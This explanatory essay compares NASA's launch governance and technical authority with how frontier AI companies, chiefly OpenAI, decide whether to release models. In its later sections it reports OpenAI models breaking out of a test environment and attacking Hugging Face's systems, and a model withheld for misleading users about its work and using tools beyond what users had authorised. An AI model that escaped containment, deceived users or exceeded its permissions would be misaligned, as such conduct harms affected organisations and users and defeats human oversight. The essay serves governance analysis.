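# NASA's launch authority as a model for decisions to release frontier AI models

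## How NASA decides to launch, and who can object

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) is the civil space agency of the United States. Its head, the Administrator, answers to the President and oversees two chains of command. The first chain builds and flies spacecraft. It consists of the mission directorates at headquarters, each responsible for a group of programmes, and the programme managers, who answer for a programme's cost, schedule and results. The second chain includes the engineering, safety and medical organisations and the directors of the field centres, where most of the staff work. Some officials in this chain hold what NASA calls technical authority. They judge the engineering, safety or health risk in a programme and do not report to its manager.

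NASA created these technical authority posts after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. They are relevant to companies that train the most capable AI models, whose leaders also have to decide whether to release something that may do harm when many of their colleagues are eager to go ahead. Whether NASA's arrangement would suit such a company depends on what a technical authority who objects can do, which is less than the title suggests.

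### From the readiness review to the final poll

A crewed launch goes through a series of go/no-go decisions, set points at which each responsible official states a position and someone then decides whether to proceed. The most thorough is the flight readiness review, in which mission managers determine whether the rocket, spacecraft and ground systems are ready. The review for Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, lasted two days and ended on 12 March. Wattles (2026) reported in CNN's *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment* that the managers were unanimous. The astronauts joined remotely from Houston to hear how the managers judged the heat shield, which protects the capsule as it re-enters the atmosphere. A similar shield had come back from the uncrewed test flight of 2022 with divots and cracks, and NASA had decided to keep the design but change the return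 path.

NPR 7120.5, NASA's requirements for running space flight programmes (NASA, 2024), divides the work of approval among several officials. The director of each centre certifies that the centre has done its part properly. The chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance and the chief health and medical officer jointly chair a separate Safety and Mission Success Review. The head of the mission directorate has the power to approve launch readiness. Lori Glaze was acting head when her directorate cleared Artemis II. The head also sets programme budgets and oversees cost and schedule, so formal approval to fly comes from the part of the agency responsible for launching on time.

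Between the review and the launch, a mission management team handles any issues still open. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (2026) reports that the Artemis II team met on 30 March, two days before the planned launch, and found no reason not to proceed. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, announced that the mission was "go". The launch team went to its stations that afternoon, and the countdown clock started ten minutes later.

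The last poll comes on launch day, during a planned pause shortly before the final minutes of the countdown. The launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson for Artemis II, asks the people in charge of each system in turn for a "go" or "no go". A single "no go" holds the count until the team clears the problem or the day's launch window closes. These people answer for the condition of their own equipment that day. Managers decided weeks earlier whether the heat shield's design was sound, and the final poll does not reopen that question.

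On the boards that run a NASA programme from week to week, the chair often makes the decision and the other members only advise. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, written for the 2007 edition of NPR 7120.5, explains how a poll works in that case. The chair may ask the members where they stand, make a decision, and then ask whether they agree with it. A member can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or raise a formal dissent. A formal dissent is NASA's form of named dissent, an objection that someone writes down and signs and that the decision-maker has to answer. The current rules keep the same choices. A member who says "go" may therefore think the decision is mistaken but have chosen to back it, so a unanimous poll is evidence only that nobody thought the matter worth taking higher.

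For a danger to people the commitment is more exacting. Some risk always remains after the engineers have done what they can, and a named person has to take formal responsibility for it, an act known as risk acceptance. For a crewed flight NASA expects four separate agreements:

- The responsible technical authorities concur, on the technical merits of the case.
- The safety organisation agrees that the risk is acceptable.
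- The people who will run the risk consent to it, either themselves or through an official spokesperson and their chain of supervisors.
- The manager in charge formally accepts the risk.

The first three agreements take nothing off the manager, who remains ultimately responsible for safety as well as for cost and schedule.

NASA published no figure for the risk it accepted on Artemis II. Before the 2022 flight, it had put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125. Wattles reported that John Honeycutt, chair of the Artemis II mission management team, was not sure such numbers meant much for a rocket that had flown once. He said only that the chance of a less than flawless mission was probably between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2. AP (2026) reported that NASA's inspector general had listed the agency's thresholds for loss of crew as 1 in 30 for Artemis missions overall and 1 in 40 for operations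 at the Moon. Officials cleared the flight without saying publicly how its risk compared with either threshold.

### What changed after Columbia

Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch, and managers had declined to obtain images in orbit that would have helped engineers judge the damage. *Technical Authority* (2007), a set of NASA training slides, lists that decision and the 1986 launch of Challenger as cases in which pressure to keep flying pushed safety aside.

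In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the engineers and safety staff who should have checked the shuttle programme depended on it for funding. In recommendation R7.5-1, the board asked NASA to set up an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements and for all waivers, which are written permissions to depart from a requirement. The authority would also identify and control hazards methodically throughout the shuttle's life and independently verify launch readiness. The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule.

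NASA reorganised its governance in 2005, and NASA (2013) later traced both technical authority and the protection of dissenting opinions to the board's findings. The new system was broader than the board had asked for, since it covered every space flight programme and included safety and medicine as well as engineering. It was weaker in one respect, because the mission directorates kept the authority to approve launch readiness.

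NASA has three technical authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance (which covers reliability and quality as well as accidents), and health and medical. All three derive from the Administrator, according to NASA's governance handbook, NPD 1000.0 (NASA, 2020). Engineering and safety authority pass first to the associate administrator, then to the chief engineer (a post NASA changed in 2026) and the chief of safety and mission assurance respectively, and then to the centre directors. Health and medical authority passes directly from the Administrator to the chief health and medical officer. Further delegations reach named individuals who work alongside a particular programme, such as the programme's chief engineer. Every delegation is formal and can be traced back to the Administrator, and the money for these people comes from outside the programme.

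For engineering and safety, the two chains meet at the associate administrator, one step below the Administrator. This official passes on engineering and safety authority and also decides whether NASA's programmes and its largest projects may move from one phase to the next.

Technical authorities lower down, at the centres, also have ties to the programmes they oversee. They stay on the centre's staff, and the centre's managers write their yearly appraisals, so the programme manager does not control their careers. But under NPR 7120.5 the programme manager must concur in the appointment of the engineer who will hold technical authority over the programme. Most engineers gained no new independence. NASA explained in 2007 that the engineers who did the detailed design and analysis could not hold technical authority because programmes paid for them. These engineers remained dependent on the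 programmes in the way the Columbia board had criticised, though they could now take a concern to a colleague outside the programme's budget.

Technical authorities sit on the boards that control a programme's design and approve changes to it, so they should hear of problems while there is still time to act. Much of what they say there is ordinary advice from an experienced engineer, and according to the NASA slides, managers could treat it as such. Their formal powers apply only to certain questions.

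### Refusing a waiver, withholding agreement, appealing

The Administrator can overrule any refusal, so a technical authority has no absolute veto over a launch. Below the Administrator, the force of an objection depends on what it is about.

A technical authority's power over a project is strongest on waivers. In a hypothetical example NASA gave in 2007, an agency standard requires pressure tanks to have a safety factor of N, and a project team using an unfamiliar composite material sets itself a higher factor to be safe. If the team later drops the extra margin or changes to a titanium tank, it can approve the change itself, because it set those requirements. To go below N, it needs a waiver from the technical authority responsible for the standard. The authority's decision binds the project, whose manager can accept it, withdraw the request or appeal to a higher level.

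The later texts leave this power in place. NPD 1000.0 makes ruling on waivers one of the basic tasks of technical authority and lets managers at the next level up overrule the decision. The requirement stands until one of them does, so a manager who dislikes the ruling has to persuade a superior to change it.

NASA requires the responsible technical authorities to formally concur with any remaining risk to safety or mission success, so if one of them withholds concurrence, the risk remains unaccepted. This is the closest thing a technical authority has to a veto over a particular flight. Any of several people can use it, without having to find a written requirement that the programme has failed to meet.

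On every other question a technical authority can only appeal, which gives the manager the advantage. If the two cannot settle a disagreement about a technical or programme decision, they take it together to the next level of both chains. They should resolve it before anyone acts, "whenever possible". But a manager who thinks it is in the programme's best interest may "proceed at risk" during the appeal, provided the next level of both chains knows. This is tolerable for a choice of material or a test plan, where a later ruling can still reverse the work, but it would make an appeal against a launch meaningless, because a launch cannot be reversed.

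NASA does not explain in NPR 7120.5 how the manager's right to proceed fits with the need for concurrence on risk. The more natural reading is that a manager cannot launch when concurrence is withheld, because the conditions for accepting the risk are unmet, and must escalate the dispute first. The text does not state this specifically for launches, so anyone who describes technical authority as a power to stop a launch is relying on this inference.

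An engineering dispute starts between the programme's chief engineer and its manager. If they and the levels above them fail to settle it, the agency's chief engineer hears the engineering side of the appeal, and the chief of safety and mission assurance hears the safety side. The Administrator hears the final appeal. Any team member, even one with no technical authority, may raise a formal dissent and take it as far as the Administrator. A centre director can ask for a faster hearing when time is short. An official who overrules a decision from below must explain the decision to the person who raised the issue.

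People outside the agency have no such right to be heard. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist, was among the former employees who thought NASA should not put a crew on Artemis II. He said he had spent months pressing the agency's leaders without success (Wattles, 2026, *Artemis II’s return to Earth will test Orion’s biggest flaw*).

Beyond refusing and appealing, NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance has had the power to suspend work. Another agency directive, NPD 1000.3C, quoted in the 2007 NASA slides, let the chief suspend any operation or project activity that posed an unacceptable risk to people, property or the success of a mission, but only in "an extreme case". It is unclear whether this power still exists, since the summary of the chief's duties in the 2024 text of NPR 7120.5 does not include it. Even if it does, the chief serves under the Administrator,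 so the power to halt work would not settle who has the last word.

These details may have changed slightly. The last listed change to NPD 1000.0 was in December 2023, and both it and the 2024 text of NPR 7120.5 have passed their printed expiry dates. NASA extended NPR 7120.5 to 31 January 2026, pending approval of a new revision, according to its online list of directives.

### What releasing an AI model means

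A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its developer, the company that trains it, runs a learning process on very large amounts of text and other data. This produces a long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer can use to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks using other programs. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the developer, whether a few customers or everyone. Most often, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface. It can then start with a small group, watch what they do, and later restrict or withdraw the model. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Before either kind of release, the developer's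 staff have often been using the model in their daily work for some time, which is called internal deployment.

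## Who decides to release an AI model today

An AI company's closest equivalent to NASA's written requirements is its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California now requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which covered twelve companies as of December 2025.

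Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. In all twelve, the company promises some kind of oversight, but that doesn't establish who makes the final decision.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three others

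Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs when it reaches each one. Under version 2.2, the one METR compared, staff tested a model and reported the results, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that drops its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, so the division of roles may also have changed.

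Google DeepMind sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which a model reaches when, without protective measures, it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company has separate levels for misuse, for automating AI research and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A governance body inside the company must find it adequate.

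Meta, Microsoft and xAI have frameworks of their own, which METR compared as they stood in December 2025:

| | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Type of threshold | How far a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Four descriptive levels, from low to critical | Numerical measures |
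| Conditions for halting a release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timing of tests set out | Yes | Yes | No |

Meta has committed to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the danger. xAI's commitment is looser, since its framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

### Which rules apply at OpenAI

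OpenAI is the fullest example, because in 2026 it both promised to rewrite its rules and refused a release. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

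In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) linked the rewrite to Astra, an unreleased model that had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards.

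OpenAI kept using its April 2025 framework while it worked on new rules, so the 2025 text applies to the decisions it made in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical and linked that judgement to the framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reported the same month that the company had not updated the framework since April 2025.

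That text lists no safeguards for a Critical model, the category Astra fell into, and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August and was planning to release Astra soon, with protections "improvised at the moment of need". OpenAI did set out safeguards for critical capabilities in *Path to Astra*, so it had some kind of standard. But it wrote that standard with a particular model waiting, so it is hard to tell whether the standard shaped the decision or the other way round.

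A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has applied since 28 May 2026 and describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. This is fair on outside testing, which the older framework includes and the newer one makes optional. But the newer document sets a lower threshold for harm, counting a single incident that kills more than 50 people, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

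### From the tests to the chief executive

OpenAI's staff run the tests during development and before release. Many are what the company calls scalable evaluations, which it can repeat quickly for each new model and occasionally checks with deeper studies. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews that report. It may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it has not and recommend no further action. It can also ask for more tests, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group's one power of its own is to approve the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and determine where the thresholds lie.

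"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. It can also decide without hearing from the group, since OpenAI states in the framework that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members and chair and decides how much money and staff the testing gets.

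The Safety Advisory Group therefore has neither the separate funding nor the required concurrence that protect NASA's technical authorities. Its members may be senior and persuasive, and leadership may nearly always follow their advice, but no step in the procedure requires their agreement.

The Frontier Governance Framework also says that if a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it until further measures have reduced the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". Legal responsibility lies with two companies in the OpenAI group, one for the United States and one for the European Union, and not with any individual. At NASA a named manager formally accepts the risk of a crewed flight, but OpenAI's document for regulators identifies nobody who does the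 same for a model. For detail on how it governs deployment, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

The public learns more about how OpenAI tests a model than about how it decides to release it. OpenAI issues a system card with each launch that describes how it assessed the model, and it also documents its assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report. Its Frontier Governance Framework does not commit the company to publishing what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether leadership agreed.

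In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a somewhat different process, in which a safety review comes before each stage of a model's life, from research through internal deployment to release. The board's safety committee oversees the resulting determinations, which the company may also take to the Safety Advisory Group. The word "may" is consistent with the older rule that leadership can act without the group.

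### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, ranks above the chief executive. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can review leadership's decisions and demand reports and information. The full board can then reverse a decision or order a different course. This is ordinary board oversight, and based on the framework's text alone, the committee would affect decisions only when it chose to step in.

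The committee gained firmer powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Until then, a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation had controlled the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. One requires the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The committee became part of the nonprofit's board and, according to Not For Private Gain, can require the corporation to reduce risks, up to halting a release. The April 2025 framework does not mention these arrangements.

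On paper, the committee has more power than any single technical authority at NASA because it can halt a release, while a technical authority can only refuse to concur and wait for a superior to decide. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's.

Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that it had asked for more data before its "final review" many other times, and that these requests had also delayed models. He reported no pushback. His mention of a final review suggests that the committee routinely examines models before release, which the written framework does not require. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or why.

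The committee has limited means to oversee the company. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them with oversight, although the nonprofit has hired staff for its charitable giving. Unlike NASA's technical authorities, who sit on a programme's own boards, the committee has to rely on what OpenAI's managers tell it. It is not publicly known whether the managers told the committee about the security failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

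The committee is also not fully independent. When the campaign group reported, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both boards, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The limits of the committee's authority are uncertain because OpenAI has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision or the board resolution that sets out what the committee may do.

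In September 2026 OpenAI named Paul Christiano to the committee and to the foundation's board, the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reported. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. He can assess technical evidence himself, which matters on a committee with no known staff, but his appointment does not give the committee people to check what it hears between meetings. The restructuring agreements also require OpenAI to have a second director who, like Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano would fill that place if he stays off the corporation's board.

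### What the framework obliges OpenAI to do

A policy can describe a careful procedure and still let the people who run it skip any step. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines whether OpenAI's policy does this, using a method from the study of how objects encourage some uses and prevent others. The method classifies each provision by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action. Only a demand or a refusal is binding. The paper applies this scale to the powers of OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee, and compares the dangers OpenAI tests for with a catalogue of 24 types of AI risk.

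An analysis of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework found that it requests some tests in three of 24 risk categories but requires none. The analysis also found that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" capability for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models against advice, particularly if a rival has already done so.

Some of these conclusions are better supported than others. The researchers found no demands partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no written policy, including NASA's rule that technical authorities must concur, could demand anything. The point about medium capability is also weak. OpenAI said it had dropped the labels "low" and "medium" from its scale because they had played no part in how it applied the framework. It had already released a model that it rated medium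 for biological and chemical risk, so its tolerance of that level, though open to objection, did not result from deleting the label.

The reading of who can overrule whom is much better supported, because it rests on explicit wording. Leadership picks the advisers, funds the tests, and may reject the advice or proceed without it. The rule against filibustering also protects leadership's freedom to act. Coggins and colleagues classed it as a refusal, one of the few provisions they placed at the strong end of the scale.

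The paper's account of the board is out of date. It describes the chief executive as co-leading the Safety and Security Committee, based on a 2024 announcement, but by 2026 Kolter was its chair. It also predates the restructuring that gave the committee the power to halt releases. The paper's stated limitations are that it covers a single framework and does not examine how that framework interacts with regulation.

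OpenAI now risks penalties in California if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that this document omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. The group's role is set out mainly in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI presents as going beyond what the law requires.

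### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had judged Critical four weeks earlier. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company had been aiming for an October launch. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has often presented new products. The new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

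Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, sometimes misleading users about what it had and had not done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

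These are faults in how the model behaves, whereas the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework mostly concern what a model could help someone do or do by itself. The framework also calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches High or Critical, so OpenAI's staff may have reviewed GPT-6.1 Astra under that requirement. OpenAI did not announce such a review, and it published no figure for how much deception would have been acceptable. Outsiders know the direction in which the model missed OpenAI's standard, but not what the standard was or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

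The public record also doesn't show who made the decision. According to Mint, researchers raised concerns during internal testing and "the company decided". Neither news report mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. Jain may have made the decision as the chief executive's delegate, recommended it, or explained a choice that others had made. The committee may have asked for a delay, as it had at least twice before. Someone responsible for sales may have objected and been overruled. The public record is consistent with all of these possibilities, and each would imply something different about how much influence a safety official has at OpenAI.

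The refusal shows that a company can decide against a release under the present arrangement, even when doing so hurts the company. It is poor evidence of what happens when safety officials and executives disagree, because no disagreement became public. The circumstances also favoured caution. OpenAI was under scrutiny for incidents over the summer in which its agents had entered other organisations' systems, and it was deciding whether to release a model that was more prone to exceeding its instructions. An executive who cared only about the company's reputation might also have held the model back.

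### The case for leaving it to executives

A release does good as well as harm, and someone has to weigh the two. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break into a hospital's computers, but it can also help the hospital repair the flaws first. The chief executive hears from people on both sides and can be dismissed for getting it wrong in either direction. If a safety official whose only power is a veto lets through a model that does serious damage, everyone will know who approved it, but nobody will find out if the official blocks a model that would have been harmless.

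Suppose, using invented figures, that a release would bring benefits worth 100 units and has a probability *p* of causing harm worth 10,000. On average, it does more good than harm if *p* is below 1%, because *p* × 10,000 is then less than 100. But an official who gets the full blame for any harm and only a tenth of the credit for the benefits weighs *p* × 10,000 against 10, and refuses whenever *p* is above 0.1%. The official therefore blocks every release with a risk between 0.1% and 1%, even though these releases would do more good than harm on average.

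The same comparison arises in designing a model. Jain told reporters that there is "a trade off" between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding laziness, a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at staying within its instructions. Jain's job evidently includes both concerns, whereas an official concerned only with keeping models within their instructions would always prefer a model that stops and asks, even if it stopped too often to be usable.

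Uncertainty about the tests strengthens the argument. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. An official who refuses a model for missing a clear pass mark is only applying a rule, but a veto based on a holistic judgement lets one person's view prevail over everyone else's. It is natural to ask why that person should not also answer for the consequences of refusing. Dividing responsibility may also make an executive less careful about a danger that someone else is supposed to catch. NASA guards against this by keeping the manager ultimately responsible for safety.

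One objection is that the executives who would do the weighing also answer for revenue. Using the same invented figures, suppose the company receives the whole benefit of 100 but would bear only a tenth of the harm of 10,000, with the rest falling on people who never dealt with it. Its chief executive then weighs *p* × 1,000 against 100 and releases the model at any risk below 10%, even though the release stops being worthwhile for everyone combined at 1%. An executive who is neither reckless nor dishonest could make this decision by counting only what reaches the company's accounts.

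California sued OpenAI in November 2026, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these claims, which concern the company as a whole more than any single release.

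OpenAI's structure partly protects safety decisions from commercial pressure, because its directors must set shareholders' interests aside on questions of safety. But under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, who also has a business to run, makes the first decision. The chief executive also chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group and sets the testing budget. This makes safety review dependent on the person whose decision it informs, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised the same kind of dependence at NASA.

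It is harder to say how often a veto would cause needless delay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the closest the company has to a body with a veto. It has formally requested a delay twice, without pushback, which hardly suggests obstruction. But its members are directors with wider duties, and a full-time safety official might behave differently.

A more immediate problem with the argument from accountability is that an executive is accountable for a release only if someone able to impose consequences can find out who decided, what advice that person had and whether they followed it. After the refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra, the board may know these things, but customers, regulators and most shareholders have no public record to consult. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argued that published information can rarely settle such questions, partly because outsiders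 cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. It proposed that independent auditors examine how a company makes its safety decisions, with access to its governance records and staff.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work within the company. According to ITPro, their assignments cover the models' behaviour, the training runs, and the company's tests and monitoring. None of the assignments covers what OpenAI's leaders do with the advice they receive.

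## The case for an independent safety authority inside the company

People who want AI companies to copy NASA object to arrangements like OpenAI's, where the chief executive picks the safety advisers, funds the tests and can reject their advice. They would give each developer a safety authority, a person or body with the same role in model releases that a technical authority has in launches. Its staff would judge a model's risk without depending on the managers who want to release it.

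The argument is that even honest, competent managers working under pressure can get used to a danger until they no longer see it as one. The best-known account of how this happens concerns the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### The teleconference before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, held a teleconference with NASA managers. Challenger was due to launch the next morning, and temperatures were forecast to be below freezing. The engineers feared that the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the boosters, would be too stiff in the cold to hold back hot gas. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers challenged this advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and told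 NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, and the engineers could measure the damage, but they could not prove that the seals would fail the next morning. A contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready before a launch, but that night the engineers found that they had to show it was not. The same incomplete evidence can lead to a delay if someone must prove that a launch is safe, but to a launch if someone must prove that it is dangerous.

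In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind the decision the "normalization of deviance". An organisation departs from one of its own safety norms, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions its members treat the departure as normal. The boosters' designers had not expected the O-rings to erode at all, but each time the shuttle came back safely with eroded O-rings, the next case of erosion looked less alarming. Vaughan concluded that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, and she rejected the idea that they were "amoral calculators" who knowingly traded lives for the schedule. On this account, dismissing them would have solved little, because their successors would have inherited the same pressures and the same record of safe flights despite erosion.

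The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, noticed a similar drift in the paperwork. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI policy site, quotes his remark that safety criteria changed "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" so that flights could stay on schedule. Managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 100,000, and engineers at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.

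The commission also found that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference, and that the officials who made the final launch decision never heard of the engineers' objection. A technical authority on the call could have withheld agreement or taken the dispute to those officials. But Vaughan's account gives a reason to doubt this remedy. Separation from the schedule would have removed one source of pressure on a safety official, but someone who had sat through years of reviews of eroded O-rings might still have come to accept them.

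### Whether AI developers are drifting

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to the companies that train frontier models. It compares Challenger with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It finds four mechanisms in these cases and argues that all four now operate together at AI developers.

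| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | At AI developers, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | The shuttle's launch had already slipped several times | Competition makes a test that could delay a release look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight with eroded seals made the next easier to approve | A release without an incident seems to confirm both the model and its tests |
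| Structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps information from those who need it | At Three Mile Island, warnings did not reach people able to act on them | Safety staff may document a problem without having any power over the release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Developers write, run and enforce the tests meant to restrain them |

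The last row has the firmest support, because developers' published safety frameworks show that they set and apply their own thresholds. The evidence on secrecy is weaker because it comes largely from safety researchers who left and said publicly that their employers put products first, and they may differ from those who stayed. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but those studies set out to apply Vaughan's concept, so they were likely to find examples of it.

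The paper recommends a safety organisation that reports separately from the people responsible for release dates. It could delay or halt a release, and the managers under pressure to ship could not override it. It would also report its findings outside the company. Staff who objected would have the right to a written answer and a hearing by someone outside that chain of managers. Before each release, the company would hold a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the release has gone badly and work out which decisions led to the failure. The company would need new evidence that a model was safe before expanding its release from a small group of customers to a larger one, even if nothing had gone wrong so far.

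In one respect this goes further than NASA, where the mission directorates still approve launch readiness.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their case. They chose three organisations that had suffered disasters, so they can show how drift works but not how often drift leads to disaster. Engineers can remove and measure an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI model is a warning at all. AI developers also know much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and some publish widely on them. Above all, the full record of a drift towards failure exists only after the failure. Barkett and colleagues concede that the signs visible today are "consistent" with drift but also with companies learning as they go.

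To distinguish learning from drift, the paper proposes checking whether changes to a company's safety policy follow new information about safety or moves by its competitors. In August 2026, OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework after its own models attacked Hugging Face, which fits learning. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause is harder to classify without knowing what prompted it. A handful of revisions is not enough to show whether the industry as a whole is learning or drifting.

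In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) propose a similar remedy despite having a very different view of AI risk. They think speculation about catastrophic future AI distracts from how accidents arise in real organisations, but they still call for senior posts dedicated to safety and incentives that reward "curmudgeons", meaning habitually critical colleagues. A company can therefore decide that its internal critics need a secure position without first settling how dangerous AI may become.

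Both papers also warn against adding procedures for their own sake. The managers in Barkett and colleagues' cases mostly followed their rules, and Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that carry out risk management as a ritual. A safety authority has to change what the decision-maker knows or can do. Three features of NASA's system could do this: separate funding, named dissent and a record of overrulings.

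### A budget that product managers cannot cut

A manager who pays for a safety check can weaken it without overruling any findings, simply by funding fewer tests so that fewer problems are found. NASA guards against this by funding its technical authorities from outside the programmes they judge.

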